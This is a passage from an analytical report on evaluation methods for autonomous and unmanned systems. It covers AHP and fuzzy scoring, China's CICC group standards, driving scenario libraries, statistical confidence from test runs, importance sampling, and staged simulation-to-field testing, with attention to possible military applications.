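Autonomy levels are too coarse to separate two drones that both replan their own routes, so evaluators also calculate scores. In *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*, Peng, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating intelligent equipment in six modules: safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration. The modules in this research proposal cover much more than autonomy, so a vehicle that drives itself well but needs a week of repairs after each outing would do badly under support.

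Combining the results of six modules into one requires deciding how much each module counts. Peng and colleagues survey the traditional methods, including networks, simulations, expert scoring and statistics. Two of them, the analytic hierarchy process and fuzzy evaluation, turn human judgments into numbers.

The American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. Evaluators break the overall goal into criteria, and those into smaller ones if necessary. They then compare the criteria two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). People tend to find this easier than assigning percentages to a long list.

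In an invented example, a panel compares two unmanned ground vehicles on perception, planning and control. It judges perception to be three times as important as planning and five times as important as control, and planning to be twice as important as control. Each judgment implies its reciprocal, so planning is one third as important as perception.

| | Perception | Planning | Control | Weight |
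|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Planning | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Control | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

To get the weights, the evaluator multiplies the three judgments in each row and takes the cube root, which gives about 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46. The evaluator then divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

The panel's judgments are slightly inconsistent. If perception is 3 times as important as planning, and planning is twice as important as control, then perception should be 6 times as important as control, but the panel said 5. The consistency check measures such discrepancies. Perfectly consistent judgments on three criteria would give the table a largest eigenvalue (a number that summarizes how the judgments fit together) of exactly 3. Here it is about 3.004. The evaluator subtracts 3, divides by 2, and divides again by 0.58, the average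 result for randomly filled tables of this size. The resulting ratio is about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the panel had said that control was 5 times as important as perception, its judgments would have been circular and the ratio would have been about 1.2.

Suppose vehicle A scores 0.9 for perception, 0.5 for planning and 0.5 for control, while vehicle B scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. With these weights, A scores 0.76 overall and B scores 0.77.

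A second panel, given the same test results, judges perception to be 5 times as important as planning and 7 times as important as control, and keeps planning at twice the importance of control. The weights become 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09, and A now leads by 0.80 to 0.75. A takes the lead once perception's weight exceeds two thirds, and the first panel had put it at 0.65. The second panel also passes the consistency check easily, with a ratio of about 0.01. The check can detect contradictions within a panel's judgments, but it can't show which of two sensible panels is right.

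Adding up scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A's excellent perception offsets its 0.5 for planning, which may be reasonable if the planner takes slow routes, but much less so if it steers the vehicle into ditches.

### Fuzzy evaluation

Fuzzy evaluation lets a score belong partly to more than one grade. With a sharp cutoff of 0.8 for "good", a vehicle scoring 0.79 is only "fair", although nobody on the test range could tell it from one scoring 0.8. In fuzzy evaluation, evaluators choose the grades and a membership function, which converts each score into degrees of membership in those grades. They then combine the degrees using weights.

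Suppose the panel treats 0.5 as entirely fair and 1.0 as entirely good, with scores in between shifting linearly from fair to good. B's perception score of 0.7 is then 0.6 fair and 0.4 good, and its two scores of 0.9 are each 0.2 fair and 0.8 good. With the first panel's weights, B as a whole is 0.46 fair and 0.54 good, and A is 0.48 fair and 0.52 good. If the panel reports the grade with the larger membership, both vehicles are graded "good", even though A's planning and control are entirely fair.

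A membership of 0.54 does not mean a 54 percent chance that the vehicle is good. It also does not reflect the amount of testing, since ten trials and ten thousand trials with the same average score produce the same membership. Peng and colleagues note that the results are relative and that evaluators need to state the scenario and limits.

### The CICC standard

The most detailed public scheme is a voluntary group standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), an association. The standard, *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (T/CICC 02007-2025), took effect on September 29, 2025. Universities, research institutes and companies drafted it, with no PLA unit among them. Its subject matter is still plainly military, since it covers enemy threats, enemy intentions and recovery after an attack.

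The standard divides the work of a group of unmanned systems into situational awareness, decision-making, planning and motion control, and gives formulas for each. Many are simple fractions whose values depend heavily on what the denominator includes.

| Index | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target detection | Targets detected ÷ targets present | False alarms |
| Recognition accuracy | Correct answers, including correct rejections ÷ all answers | Poor detection of rare targets |
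| Warning accuracy | True warnings ÷ warnings issued | Attacks that came without a warning |
| Anomaly detection | Anomalies detected ÷ anomalies that occurred | False alarms |
| Conflict avoidance | Conflicts avoided ÷ potential conflicts detected | Collisions that nobody saw coming |
| Replanning quality | New plan's score ÷ original or reference plan's score | A bad original plan |

Suppose a camera looks at 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks. If it never reports a tank, its recognition accuracy is 99 percent and its detection rate is zero, so testers can find the failure by reading the two indices together. A warning system that correctly warns of one attack and gives no warning of the next nine has perfect warning accuracy, but the standard's section on prediction has no index for missed attacks and pairs warning accuracy only with speed.

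Other formulas are not yet specified well enough for two laboratories to count on getting the same answer. The index for a comfortable trajectory adds speeds to accelerations, so the total changes if a tester switches from meters per second to kilometers per hour. CICC also requires evaluators to normalize all the indices to a common scale before combining them. For environmental perception, it names min-max normalization, which sets the worst value in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1. Lower numbers are better for delays and tracking errors, so the evaluator would have to reverse the scale, but the standard gives no formula for doing so.

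The weights come partly from experts and partly from the test data. Experts first rank the indices by importance. The evaluator then calculates each index's entropy, which measures how evenly its values are spread across the systems or task samples being compared. An index on which all the systems perform almost alike has high entropy and gets little weight because it barely distinguishes them. The expert ranking sets the order of the weights, and entropy determines how far apart they are. If the data contradict the experts' order for two neighboring indices, both get equal weight.

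This makes sense for choosing between competitors but can give badly misleading results when the question is whether any of them is good enough. For example, two drone groups might be scored only on their success in coordinating routes and in avoiding conflicts. If the first group scores 0.90 and 0.50 and the second 0.60 and 0.51, both fail to avoid about half of the conflicts they detect. If the experts ranked coordination first, the formulas would give conflict avoidance a weight of about 0.2 percent, because the two groups are almost equally bad at it. Testing a third group that avoids every conflict would raise that weight and change the first group's overall score, even though the first group's behavior stayed the same.

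Finally, the standard sorts the total score into three bands. A score from 0 to 0.35 is "simple intelligence", which covers basic perception and keeping formation without collisions inside the group. A score from 0.35 to 0.75 is "group collaboration", which includes recognizing stationary targets, avoiding stationary obstacles and sharing some resources. A score above 0.75 is "group intelligence", which includes recognizing moving targets, judging intentions in real time and handling sudden, complex tasks.

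The calculation does not ensure that a group's score matches the description of its band. A group that scores 0.8 on an easy course with stationary obstacles falls in the band for groups that steer around moving ones, because the CICC total has no term for the difficulty of the test. ALFUS avoids this problem by scoring the environment separately.

CICC suggests thresholds as a possible condition for combat use, such as a minimum of 0.8 for threat assessment and for warning accuracy, and a maximum prediction delay of 200 milliseconds. These thresholds are not part of the calculation of the final band, so a system could miss one and still earn the top grade.

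### What a grade can certify

A level or score can support a narrow claim, such as that a drone replanned its route without human help in a stated set of trials. Such a claim is useful for writing requirements or planning further research. NIST recommends using the summary levels to specify requirements and communicate, and the detailed measurements to test and evaluate. An appraisal board following that advice would specify a level at the start of a project and examine the separate results at the end.

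A high autonomy level does not show that a system is safe or effective. A drone at level 4 of the American scale can choose a new route through its own side's air defenses, which a competent operator would steer a level 1 drone around. Greater independence can make an error more harmful, because nobody may notice it in time to correct it. NIST suggests that risk grows as a system's capability falls further short of what its mission requires, and that some risk may remain even when the system meets every requirement.

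A single score is especially unreliable after retraining. Suppose a reconnaissance drone recognizes 60 percent of vehicles in snow and 90 percent on sand, and after retraining, 80 percent in snow and 70 percent on sand. If the two conditions count equally, its score is 0.75 both times. A board that saw only the score would conclude nothing had changed, even though a desert unit would receive a worse drone.

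A separate minimum for each condition would catch this. If the minimum were 75 percent, the drone would fail in snow before retraining and on sand afterward. A board could likewise require equipment to pass the safety module of Peng and colleagues before adding up its scores on the other five. Because the PLA rarely publishes its rulings, outsiders cannot tell whether its boards use composite scores or what minimums they set.

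## Scenario libraries, from road vehicles to military platforms

A system's grade or score depends heavily on the situations it was tested in. A scenario library is a structured, reusable collection of test situations with adjustable parameters. The car industry has built large ones to test automated driving, and China has a well-developed set of civilian libraries and standards. It is less clear how much of this is useful for testing a military vehicle that has to cross rough ground while an enemy tries to stop it.

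### Building a library around one hidden obstacle

Suppose a driverless vehicle is following a truck that blocks its view of a stationary car ahead. The truck swerves into the next lane, and the car appears directly in front of the vehicle.

Engineers can add this situation to a library by recording it or inventing it. To record it, they drive cars fitted with cameras and lidar (a laser that measures distance) over long distances, then search the data for sudden swerves. They can also use the recordings to measure how often such swerves happen in ordinary traffic. Because dangerous situations are rare, engineers also write scenarios from accident reports, traffic rules and their own experience, but they do not know how often these invented scenarios happen.

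Engineers next describe the situation in layers, so that they can change one part and keep the rest. PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, used six layers. The military column here is an invented equivalent.

| Layer | Public road | Military supply route |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Dry, straight asphalt | Rutted track with loose gravel |
| Roadside structures | Signs and crash barriers | Ditches and ruined walls |
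| Temporary changes | Roadworks | Shell craters |
| Movable objects | The truck and the stationary car | A lead truck and a burned-out vehicle |
| Weather and light | Low sun | Smoke and darkness |
| Digital information | A traffic warning by radio | Jammed radio, false position signals |

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, proposed in 2018 that developers define scenarios at three successive levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the lead vehicle swerves and reveals a stationary one". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a speed of 30 to 80 kilometers per hour and a distance of 15 to 80 meters at which the stationary vehicle comes into view. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the only one of the three that can be run.

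In one concrete scenario, the vehicle travels at 60 kilometers per hour and the car appears 40 meters ahead. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it covers about 8 meters before it brakes. Braking at 7 meters per second squared on dry asphalt takes another 20 meters, so it stops in time. On gravel, where it may manage only 4 meters per second squared, it needs 43 meters in all and hits the car.

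The choice of ranges therefore matters as much as the choice of situation. If an engineer had tested only cases where the car appears at least 45 meters ahead, the vehicle would have passed on both surfaces at that speed.

Testers can't run every possible scenario, since even five parameters with five values each give 3,125 concrete scenarios. A balanced selection of 25 can include every pair of values for any two parameters. The orthogonal designs that Zhou proposed for in-service assessment use the same idea. Testers can also pick the most dangerous cases, or draw cases at random in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

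Coverage is the share of the library's possibilities that the tests have tried, and it depends on what the testers count. Those 25 tests cover 100 percent of the pairs of values but only 0.8 percent of the full combinations. They cover none of the situations missing from the library, so if nobody had thought of the swerving truck, testers could truthfully report full coverage for a vehicle that would hit the car.

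### China's civilian libraries and standards

The China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC), a state-owned testing and research group, is a leading builder of driving scenarios. One of its subsidiaries had 1 million kilometers of road recordings and a library of about 50,000 scenarios, according to *ADGenerator*, an undated account by a CATARC expert on the website of ASAM, an association that sets simulation file formats. The library's software turns recordings into files that five commercial simulators can run, then produces variations by changing vehicle speeds and the timing of maneuvers. Chinese universities and car companies already use it.

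The software selects the more dangerous variations partly by time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the vehicle's closing speed. In the 40-meter example, that is 2.4 seconds. Before the swerve, the vehicle and the truck are moving at the same speed, so the time to collision with the truck is infinite. A filter will identify this scenario as dangerous before the swerve only if it also measures the distance to the car that the vehicle cannot yet see.

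ASAM's *Members Profile* credits another subsidiary, Automotive Data of China, with more than 500,000 kilometers of driving data. The two collections may overlap, so adding the figures could count some data twice. University of Warwick's *China welcomes world's largest scenario database for autonomous vehicle safety* (2021) announced that the same subsidiary had joined Safety Pool, an international scenario database.

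China has also adopted international standards on scenario vocabulary and scenario-based safety evaluation. Science and Technology Daily's *China Leads World in Autonomous Car Testing* (2025) describes another international standard, on generating test cases. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it would support work from simulation to scenario databases and physical test sites.

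*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists the following stages for the main test standards and safety rules as of late November 2026. The guide's compiler used language models and asks readers to check the official texts. "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 41798-2022 | Track tests | Published, recommended |
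| GB/T 44719-2024 | Public road tests | In force, recommended |
| GB/T 47025-2026 | Simulation tests | In force since January 2026, recommended |
| GB 44721-2026 | Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems | Mandatory from July 1, 2027 |
| Six guidance documents | AI in vehicles, including tests of end-to-end driving systems | Drafts, open for comment until December 10, 2026 |

A Level 3 system drives itself under set conditions but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no one to take over within its conditions. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported that regulators have published the final text of the mandatory standard for both. Manufacturers will have to run simulation, field and road tests, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). According to the guide,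 the system must also be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

*Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a commentary from a Beijing vehicle-testing institute, describes four emergency tests in the track standard. In one, a lead car cuts out of the lane and reveals a hidden obstacle, a stationary vehicle. The vehicle under test must pass each test three times out of three.

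The commentary also notes that the standard covers only concrete and asphalt with good grip, with no requirements for gravel, mud or snow. The standard also omits targets such as the herds of cattle and sheep that drivers meet on country roads. Testers do not have to record the distance between the vehicle and other objects, so stopping 20 centimeters short of a car counts the same as stopping 10 meters short. Feng and colleagues want them to record it, which would give them much more information from each run. They also acknowledge that track tests cannot cover every possible scenario.

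The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 44719-2024* (2024) requires a vehicle to complete at least 72 hours of effective testing on public roads. The vehicle must not cause an accident or force the test driver to step in, except for reasons such as a change of route. The developer may not change the driving software or hardware during the test. The PLA imposes the same fixed-configuration requirement on its equipment.

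The civilian vehicles most similar to small military ground robots are driverless delivery and street-cleaning vehicles. CIVEE, a Guangzhou industry association, covers these in a voluntary group standard, *Technical Specification for Road Testing and Demonstration Application of Driverless Equipment* (2025). In its obstacle test, the vehicle reaches its top speed at least 30 meters before two traffic cones or a barrier and has to avoid hitting them. In another test, a pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from a collision. The vehicle gets one run at each of up to 18 scenarios, on flat, dry pavement in good visibility, and the test ends at the first failure.

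### How many clean runs are enough

If a vehicle's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers need 299 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 for a rate below 1 in 1,000. The number of runs is roughly three divided by the failure rate. If testers plan to allow for one failure, they need 473 runs to support the 1-in-100 claim.

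By this measure, passing the standards' tests proves little on its own. Three passes out of three show only that the failure rate in that test is below about 63 percent, and a vehicle that fails half the time will pass all three runs one time in eight. If the accident rate is constant, driving for 72 hours without causing an accident shows only that the vehicle causes fewer than one every 24 hours on average. These tests make more sense as a check on evidence the manufacturer has already collected. The mandatory standard uses them this way, since inspectors will also review the manufacturer's safety file.

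Collecting stronger evidence is slow. If crews need 20 minutes to reset the truck and the stationary car, 2,995 runs take about 1,000 hours. Developers therefore do most of the runs in simulation, which helps only if the simulator is realistic enough.

The calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent and testers draw them from the conditions of use. Repeating one concrete scenario 299 times in a simulator that always returns the same result counts as only one run. A result applies only to the mix of conditions in the runs, so a board that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 on each of six kinds of terrain needs 299 runs without a failure on each, or 1,794 in all.

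### Importance sampling

Most runs drawn from ordinary traffic are uneventful, so they teach testers little about crashes. With importance sampling, testers deliberately run dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for this in the calculation. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives the correction as a likelihood ratio, L = dp/dp̃, where p describes how often situations occur in reality and p̃ how often they occur in the test. The estimated failure rate is then

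P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × L(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the situation in run i, and I is 1 if the vehicle failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a hidden car appears at short range once in every 10,000 episodes of following another vehicle. Testers include the hidden car in 500 of 1,000 simulated episodes. Each of these 500 gets a weight equal to the hidden car's frequency in traffic divided by its frequency in the simulation, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the vehicle under test crashes in 100 of them and in none of the others, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 crashes per 100,000 episodes. Testers would need about 5.6 million episodes drawn directly from ordinary traffic to get an equally precise estimate.

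The method depends on testers knowing which scenarios are dangerous. If the vehicle also fails on loose gravel, and the testers almost never include gravel, their estimate will probably be too low. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes one remedy, which is to find the most likely scenario in each separate dangerous region and sample around all of them.

In 2023 Feng Shuo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan published a well-known paper in *Nature*, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous maneuvers at the moments when these would reveal most about the vehicle under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because nearly all driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

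They then drove a real automated vehicle on a highway track and an urban track while a computer added simulated traffic to what the vehicle perceived. Their method estimated the vehicle's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have. The simulated traffic was more dangerous than normal, but they corrected for this, so the result was still an estimate for normal driving.

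Later researchers have extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines dense reinforcement learning with adaptive testing, which uses early results to help shape later tests. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the technique as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose failures. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), at Tongji University in Shanghai, review a broader family of learned scenario generators, including ones that use adversarial methods or large language models.

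### Evidence of transfer to military use

The open literature does not appear to contain a PLA test plan that cites the track standard, or a defense firm's report on testing an unmanned military vehicle on CATARC scenarios. Either would document a transfer from road vehicles to military platforms. The literature does contain several weaker links between the two.

PLA researchers have studied road-vehicle testing. The 2015 review by Li, Tang and colleagues covers the Navlab drive and American robot races. It shows interest in the methods, but not that a test base has adopted them.

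Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with long-standing defense ties, have written for both car and weapons engineers. In 2014 Sun Yang, Xiong Guangming and Chen Huiyan published a method for scoring unmanned ground vehicles in the journal *Automotive Engineering*. A year later Sun and Chen published *Research on test and evaluation of unmanned ground vehicles* in *Acta Armamentarii*, the journal of the China Ordnance Society. It is unclear whether methods passed from road vehicles to military platforms or the other way, because both articles concern unmanned ground vehicles and the 2014 one covers scoring rather than building a scenario library.

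The same university's research portal also lists *Research on Construction Method and Application of Autonomous Driving Test Scenario Database* (2020), a paper on using simulation to pick dangerous cases for a proving ground. This is even weaker evidence of a link to the university, because the portal marks the paper as externally published, which usually means that an author wrote it while working elsewhere. The listing also does not show that the university applied the method to military vehicles.

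In 2018 the city of Zhuhai, the boat maker Yunzhou and other partners began developing a shared sea test area for unmanned vessels near the Wanshan islands. Yunzhou sells survey boats to civilian customers and exhibited a missile-armed boat at that year's Zhuhai air show. Sharing a site makes it easier to exchange methods, but it is not evidence that the navy uses a scenario library. Naval engineers could also build one without borrowing from road-vehicle libraries, because the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea already describe situations such as two vessels crossing.

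Similar methods can have separate origins. Zhou's assessment plan for infantry fighting vehicles uses orthogonal design to vary several factors over set values, much as a logical scenario does, but orthogonal design is a general statistical technique far older than automated driving. Scenario layers and importance sampling are also published, so a military laboratory could adopt them without contacting CATARC, and outsiders might never see evidence of the transfer.

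### When an enemy chooses the scenario

The argument for reusing road scenarios is strongest for driving itself. An unmanned supply truck has to stay on its route, keep its distance and stop for a wreck. A library of road scenarios would give the truck's developers a tested file format and many useful cases, though they would have to add mud, craters and tracks without lane markings.

The statistics transfer less well to military platforms. Engineers can measure how often different situations occur in ordinary traffic, and they have plenty of data. Companies had driven more than 34.55 million test kilometers in Shanghai by the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Shanghai's Fully Unmanned Driving Operation Mileage Exceeds 5,000 km in 2025*. Other drivers make mistakes, but very few of them study a vehicle's weaknesses in order to make it crash, as an enemy might.

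An enemy can deliberately create the situations in which a vehicle fails. In the importance-sampling example, the vehicle crashed in 20 percent of the episodes with a hidden car, but such episodes were so rare that the overall crash rate was 2 in 100,000. If an enemy learns of this weakness and arranges a similar obstacle on every trip, the overall rate rises to 20 percent with no change in the vehicle. The weights used to calculate the original rate were correct for peacetime traffic but are useless under these conditions. Estimating new weights from past wars would be difficult because, as Chinese writers complain, combat data is scarce.

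This objection applies to some parts of a scenario more than others. An enemy cannot choose the soil or make it snow, though it can wait for snow before attacking. It can choose the obstacles, though placing them takes time and exposes the people who do it. A test base could sample soil and weather from ordinary records and treat the obstacle as the enemy's choice. If a vehicle fails in 2 percent of runs with one obstacle, 5 percent with another and 40 percent with a third, the base should report the 40 percent if an enemy could realistically use the third obstacle. An average weighted by how often each obstacle occurs in peacetime might be close to 2 percent.

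The criteria for passing also change. When a civilian vehicle meets something it does not understand, stopping is usually the safe response. A military truck that stops for every suspicious object is easy to ambush, because an enemy can halt it with a cardboard box. The Guangzhou standard requires a vehicle that meets a manhole cover or steel plate to slow down and drive over it or steer around it, and fails a vehicle that stops. A military vehicle faces the same choice with the added risk that the plate may conceal a mine.

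Learned scenario generators could stand in for an enemy by searching for obstacles that defeat the truck. They are good at finding failures, which developers can then fix. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. If the truck survives all 299 ambushes that testers try, they can't claim 95 percent confidence that it will survive 99 percent of real ones, because their ambushes were not a random sample of what an enemy would do and may leave out some that an enemy would think of.

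## Testing in simulation, with hardware in the loop, and in the field

Chinese test methods usually run scenarios in simulation, in the field, and in an intermediate step called hardware-in-the-loop testing (半实物仿真). In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real components operate in a simulated environment.

The most detailed public procedure is T/CICC 02008-2025, a group standard for verification testing of drones, ground vehicles and boats that work together. CICC issued it on September 29, 2025, along with its scheme for scoring groups of unmanned systems. Sixteen organizations drafted the standard, including the Chinese Flight Test Establishment, Beijing Institute of Technology, Southeast University, the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan, several software and testing firms, and an agricultural development company from Qiandao Lake. None is a PLA unit. The standard is voluntary, and open sources do not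 appear to show that any PLA appraisal has used it.

### Three stages and a review after each

| Stage | What is real | What testers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | Only the software | Do the algorithms, communication protocols and plans work, even in extreme conditions? |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The software and some hardware, such as a flight computer or radio | Does the hardware keep up, and does it cope with delays and lost data? |
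| Physical test | Vehicles, sensors and surroundings | Does the group complete its mission despite jamming, rough ground and changes of task? |

Each stage has the same seven steps. The crew prepares the site or simulation, checks the equipment, runs the test, collects the data, calculates the scores, writes a report and submits it to a stage review. The group moves to the next stage only if it passes the review. The standard does not specify who conducts the review or what score is good enough.

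Testing in simulation first makes economic sense, because a mistake that takes an afternoon of programming to fix there may destroy a drone in the field. But field crews see only the systems that did well in simulation, so an inaccurate simulator may eliminate a system that would have worked.

In the physical tests, crews deliberately introduce disturbances and faults. They blow wind at a drone with portable fans, use a software command to limit a motor, cover a satellite antenna, or unplug a sensor. They also order one vehicle to leave the radio network and time how long the others take to reconnect. The vehicles' missions include searching an area together and surrounding a moving target.

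Other Chinese work shows these kinds of tests in use, at least for research and engineering. In *Research on autonomous collaborative capability verification of unmanned swarm based on meta-combat domain*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran simulated battles to check whether mixed groups of drones could observe, decide and act on their own. Several of these researchers belong to PLA Units 91351 and 91550. Wu and Chen (2025), in *Design and Implementation of Collaborative Operation and Evaluation System Based on Semi-physical Simulation*, cite the difficulty and cost of trials in real surroundings and describe a hardware-in-the-loop system for checking how well equipment works with other weapons after design or maintenance. One of the paper's two home institutions is a state-owned machinery factory in Wuhu.

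A drone-testing company has a similar reason for building a mixed testbed. *Design and Implementation of a Joint Simulation Test Platform Based on LVC*, by Xue and Pan, argues that assessing one platform at a time under standard conditions is no longer enough. LVC stands for live, virtual and constructive: real people using real equipment, real people using simulators, and simulated people using simulated equipment.

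### Threat assessment through the three stages

Threat assessment software estimates how dangerous each enemy object is. Suppose two drones and an unmanned boat guard a harbor, and three unknown boats approach. One heads straight for the entrance while the other two circle farther out.

In the digital simulation, testers give the software processed data instead of sensor signals. The data include each object's position and type, with a confidence value, as well as the terrain, the weather and the enemy's pattern of behavior. CICC wants some cases to involve several threats acting together, and others to involve deception. In the harbor scenario, the scenario's writer might decide that the boat heading for the entrance is a decoy and the circling boats will attack. Testers can then easily score the software's answer against the writer's decision. They then add noise and remove some data to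 see whether the software still gets the answer right.

In the hardware-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the computer it will use in service. A simulator sends the software live data in the same format as the real system's. Testers record how long the software takes to produce a threat level and how much memory and processing power it uses. If the harbor defenders need 20 seconds to respond, software that correctly identifies the attackers 15 seconds before they arrive is too slow.

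In the physical test, real sensors observe real boats as they approach. The software has to work even when glare hides one of the circling boats or two sensors register the same boat as two objects.

The correct answer is also less certain now. The standard lets testers establish ground truth about threats and intentions through later analysis, expert judgment or high-confidence intelligence sources. Expert judgment is reasonable when nothing better is available, but it can distort the score. Suppose the question is whether a boat is attacking or feinting, and the experts are right 90 percent of the time. A perfect system would score 90 percent, because it would disagree with the experts whenever they were wrong. A system that is also right 90 percent of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A system trained on the same experts' past judgments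 might copy their mistakes and score close to 100 percent, although it too is right only 90 percent of the time.

In a staged trial, testers could avoid much of this problem by having the opposing crews write down their orders and seal them before the run. The testers would still need expert judgment when a crew departs from its orders.

The rules for scoring intent recognition are also inconsistent. CICC's scoring standard divides the number of intentions correctly identified by the number the enemy had, while the testing standard divides it by the number of judgments the system made. If the enemy has ten intentions during a trial, and the system judges six of them and gets five right, it scores 50 percent under CICC's scoring standard and 83 percent under the testing standard. In what looks like a drafting slip, the testing standard also has testers enter the number of targets present where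 they should record the number recognized correctly.

### What the numbers control

| Subject | Figure in the standard |
|---|---|
| Size of the group | 2 to 8, 9 to 20, or more than 20 vehicles |
| Communication delay | 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds |
| Airspace | At least 2 by 2 kilometers, up to 500 meters high |
| Reference position from corrected satellite signals | Within 5 centimeters horizontally and 10 vertically |
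| Lost data | At most 1 percent |
| Clock difference between vehicles | At most 10 milliseconds |
| Delay in sending status data | At most 200 milliseconds |

If messages arrive two seconds late, a drone flying at 20 meters per second has moved 40 meters in that time, so two drones flying toward each other may be 80 meters closer than their last reported positions. Testers also have to test how the system handles satellite outages and the loss of vehicles. The test site needs open ground, hills, woods, roads, a mock town and a body of water.

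The weather requirement is weaker. Tests must cover at least a sunny day, rain at dusk and fog at night. If a camera does badly in rain at dusk, testers cannot tell from these three combinations whether the rain or the poor light was the cause. Testing the other six combinations of these weather and light conditions would separate the two effects but triple the number of runs.

Some of the measurement limits are also looser than they seem. The permitted clock difference of 10 milliseconds can add 20 centimeters of error to the position of a drone flying at 20 meters per second, which is four times the permitted horizontal error in position. The synchronizing equipment has a tighter limit of 1 millisecond, which would reduce the added error to 2 centimeters. A recorder that takes 100 readings a second collects 60,000 in ten minutes, and the limit on lost data allows 600 of them to be missing.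 This hardly matters if the missing readings are scattered, but if they are consecutive, testers lose six seconds of data, which could include a collision between two vehicles.

All these numbers describe test conditions or measurement quality. The testing standard sets no numerical pass mark for perception, decision-making or any other autonomous function, and the thresholds of 0.8 in the scoring standard are only examples of common practice. A laboratory could truthfully report that it tested a system according to T/CICC 02008-2025 even if the system judged threats correctly 55 percent of the time, so a buyer would also have to ask for the score.

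The testing standard also does not specify which tests to repeat after a system changes its own rules, although it covers use and maintenance as well as development. The architecture standard in the same CICC series requires unmanned systems to be able to improve their rules automatically from data on past missions. A group could therefore pass all three stages and later follow different rules from those tested.

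### How one fault can spoil a mission

The CICC procedure tests functions separately and then combines their scores, but in a real mission a small fault in one component can cause trouble several steps later. *Task reliability evaluation method for autonomous intelligent system based on multi-agent approach* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Chinese Journal of Ship Research*, describes a way to simulate these delayed effects. Yang and colleagues work at a China State Shipbuilding Corporation institute and Harbin Institute of Technology. The system they model is plainly military, because its commands include orders to strike.

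The model represents each component as an agent, which here means a software object with its own state and rules. The agents form a two-layer network. In the first layer, information travels from the sensors to the software that identifies targets, judges threats and chooses actions. In the second, faults spread between components.

In the model, a brief shortage of onboard processing capacity slows threat judgment. If the delay exceeds the time limit, the mission fails even though no component has broken down. The model also includes worn disks, late messages, inaccurate actuators, and recognition errors caused by rain, snow, fog, dust or glare.

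Yang and colleagues divide a mission into six stages: searching for the target, perceiving it, understanding the situation, deciding, controlling the system, and carrying out the action. Most stages have several criteria for success. The understanding stage, for example, limits how long target recognition and threat judgment can take and sets how accurate they must be. Their simulation program, built in AnyLogic, can run one mission in detail or repeat it many times with random faults. The share of these repeated runs that succeed is the estimated reliability.

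Simulation is useful here because engineers can't simply multiply the reliabilities of the stages when their failures are linked. If six stages each succeed 98 percent of the time and fail independently, the whole mission succeeds 0.98⁶, or about 89 percent, of the time. But if a processor fault ruins both understanding and deciding in 10 percent of missions, and nothing else makes them fail, each of those stages is 90 percent reliable. Multiplying gives 81 percent, but both stages succeed in 90 percent of missions because they fail in the same ones.

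In the paper's simulated test case, the method produced reliability estimates for typical missions and identified the most important faults. This result supports using the method to compare designs. Showing that the estimates are accurate would require records from real vessels, especially for learned functions. The model includes a recognition network's accuracy as one of its criteria, but testers still have to measure how much fog reduces that accuracy.

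### Parallel testing

When simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and field tests are run as separate stages, a field crew may discover that the simulator was wrong long after the simulated tests have ended. Parallel testing runs a virtual and a physical test site together and uses each to update the other. It is based on parallel systems, which Fei-Yue Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation proposed in 2004 as a way to manage complex systems.

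Fei-Yue Wang's approach, usually abbreviated as ACP, has three parts. Artificial systems are software counterparts of a real system, including the people in it. Computational experiments use these counterparts to try many possible situations. In parallel execution, the real and artificial systems run side by side, and people use the differences between them to correct the artificial one and guide the real one. *Parallel Robotics and Parallel Unmanned Systems* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to robots and unmanned vehicles.

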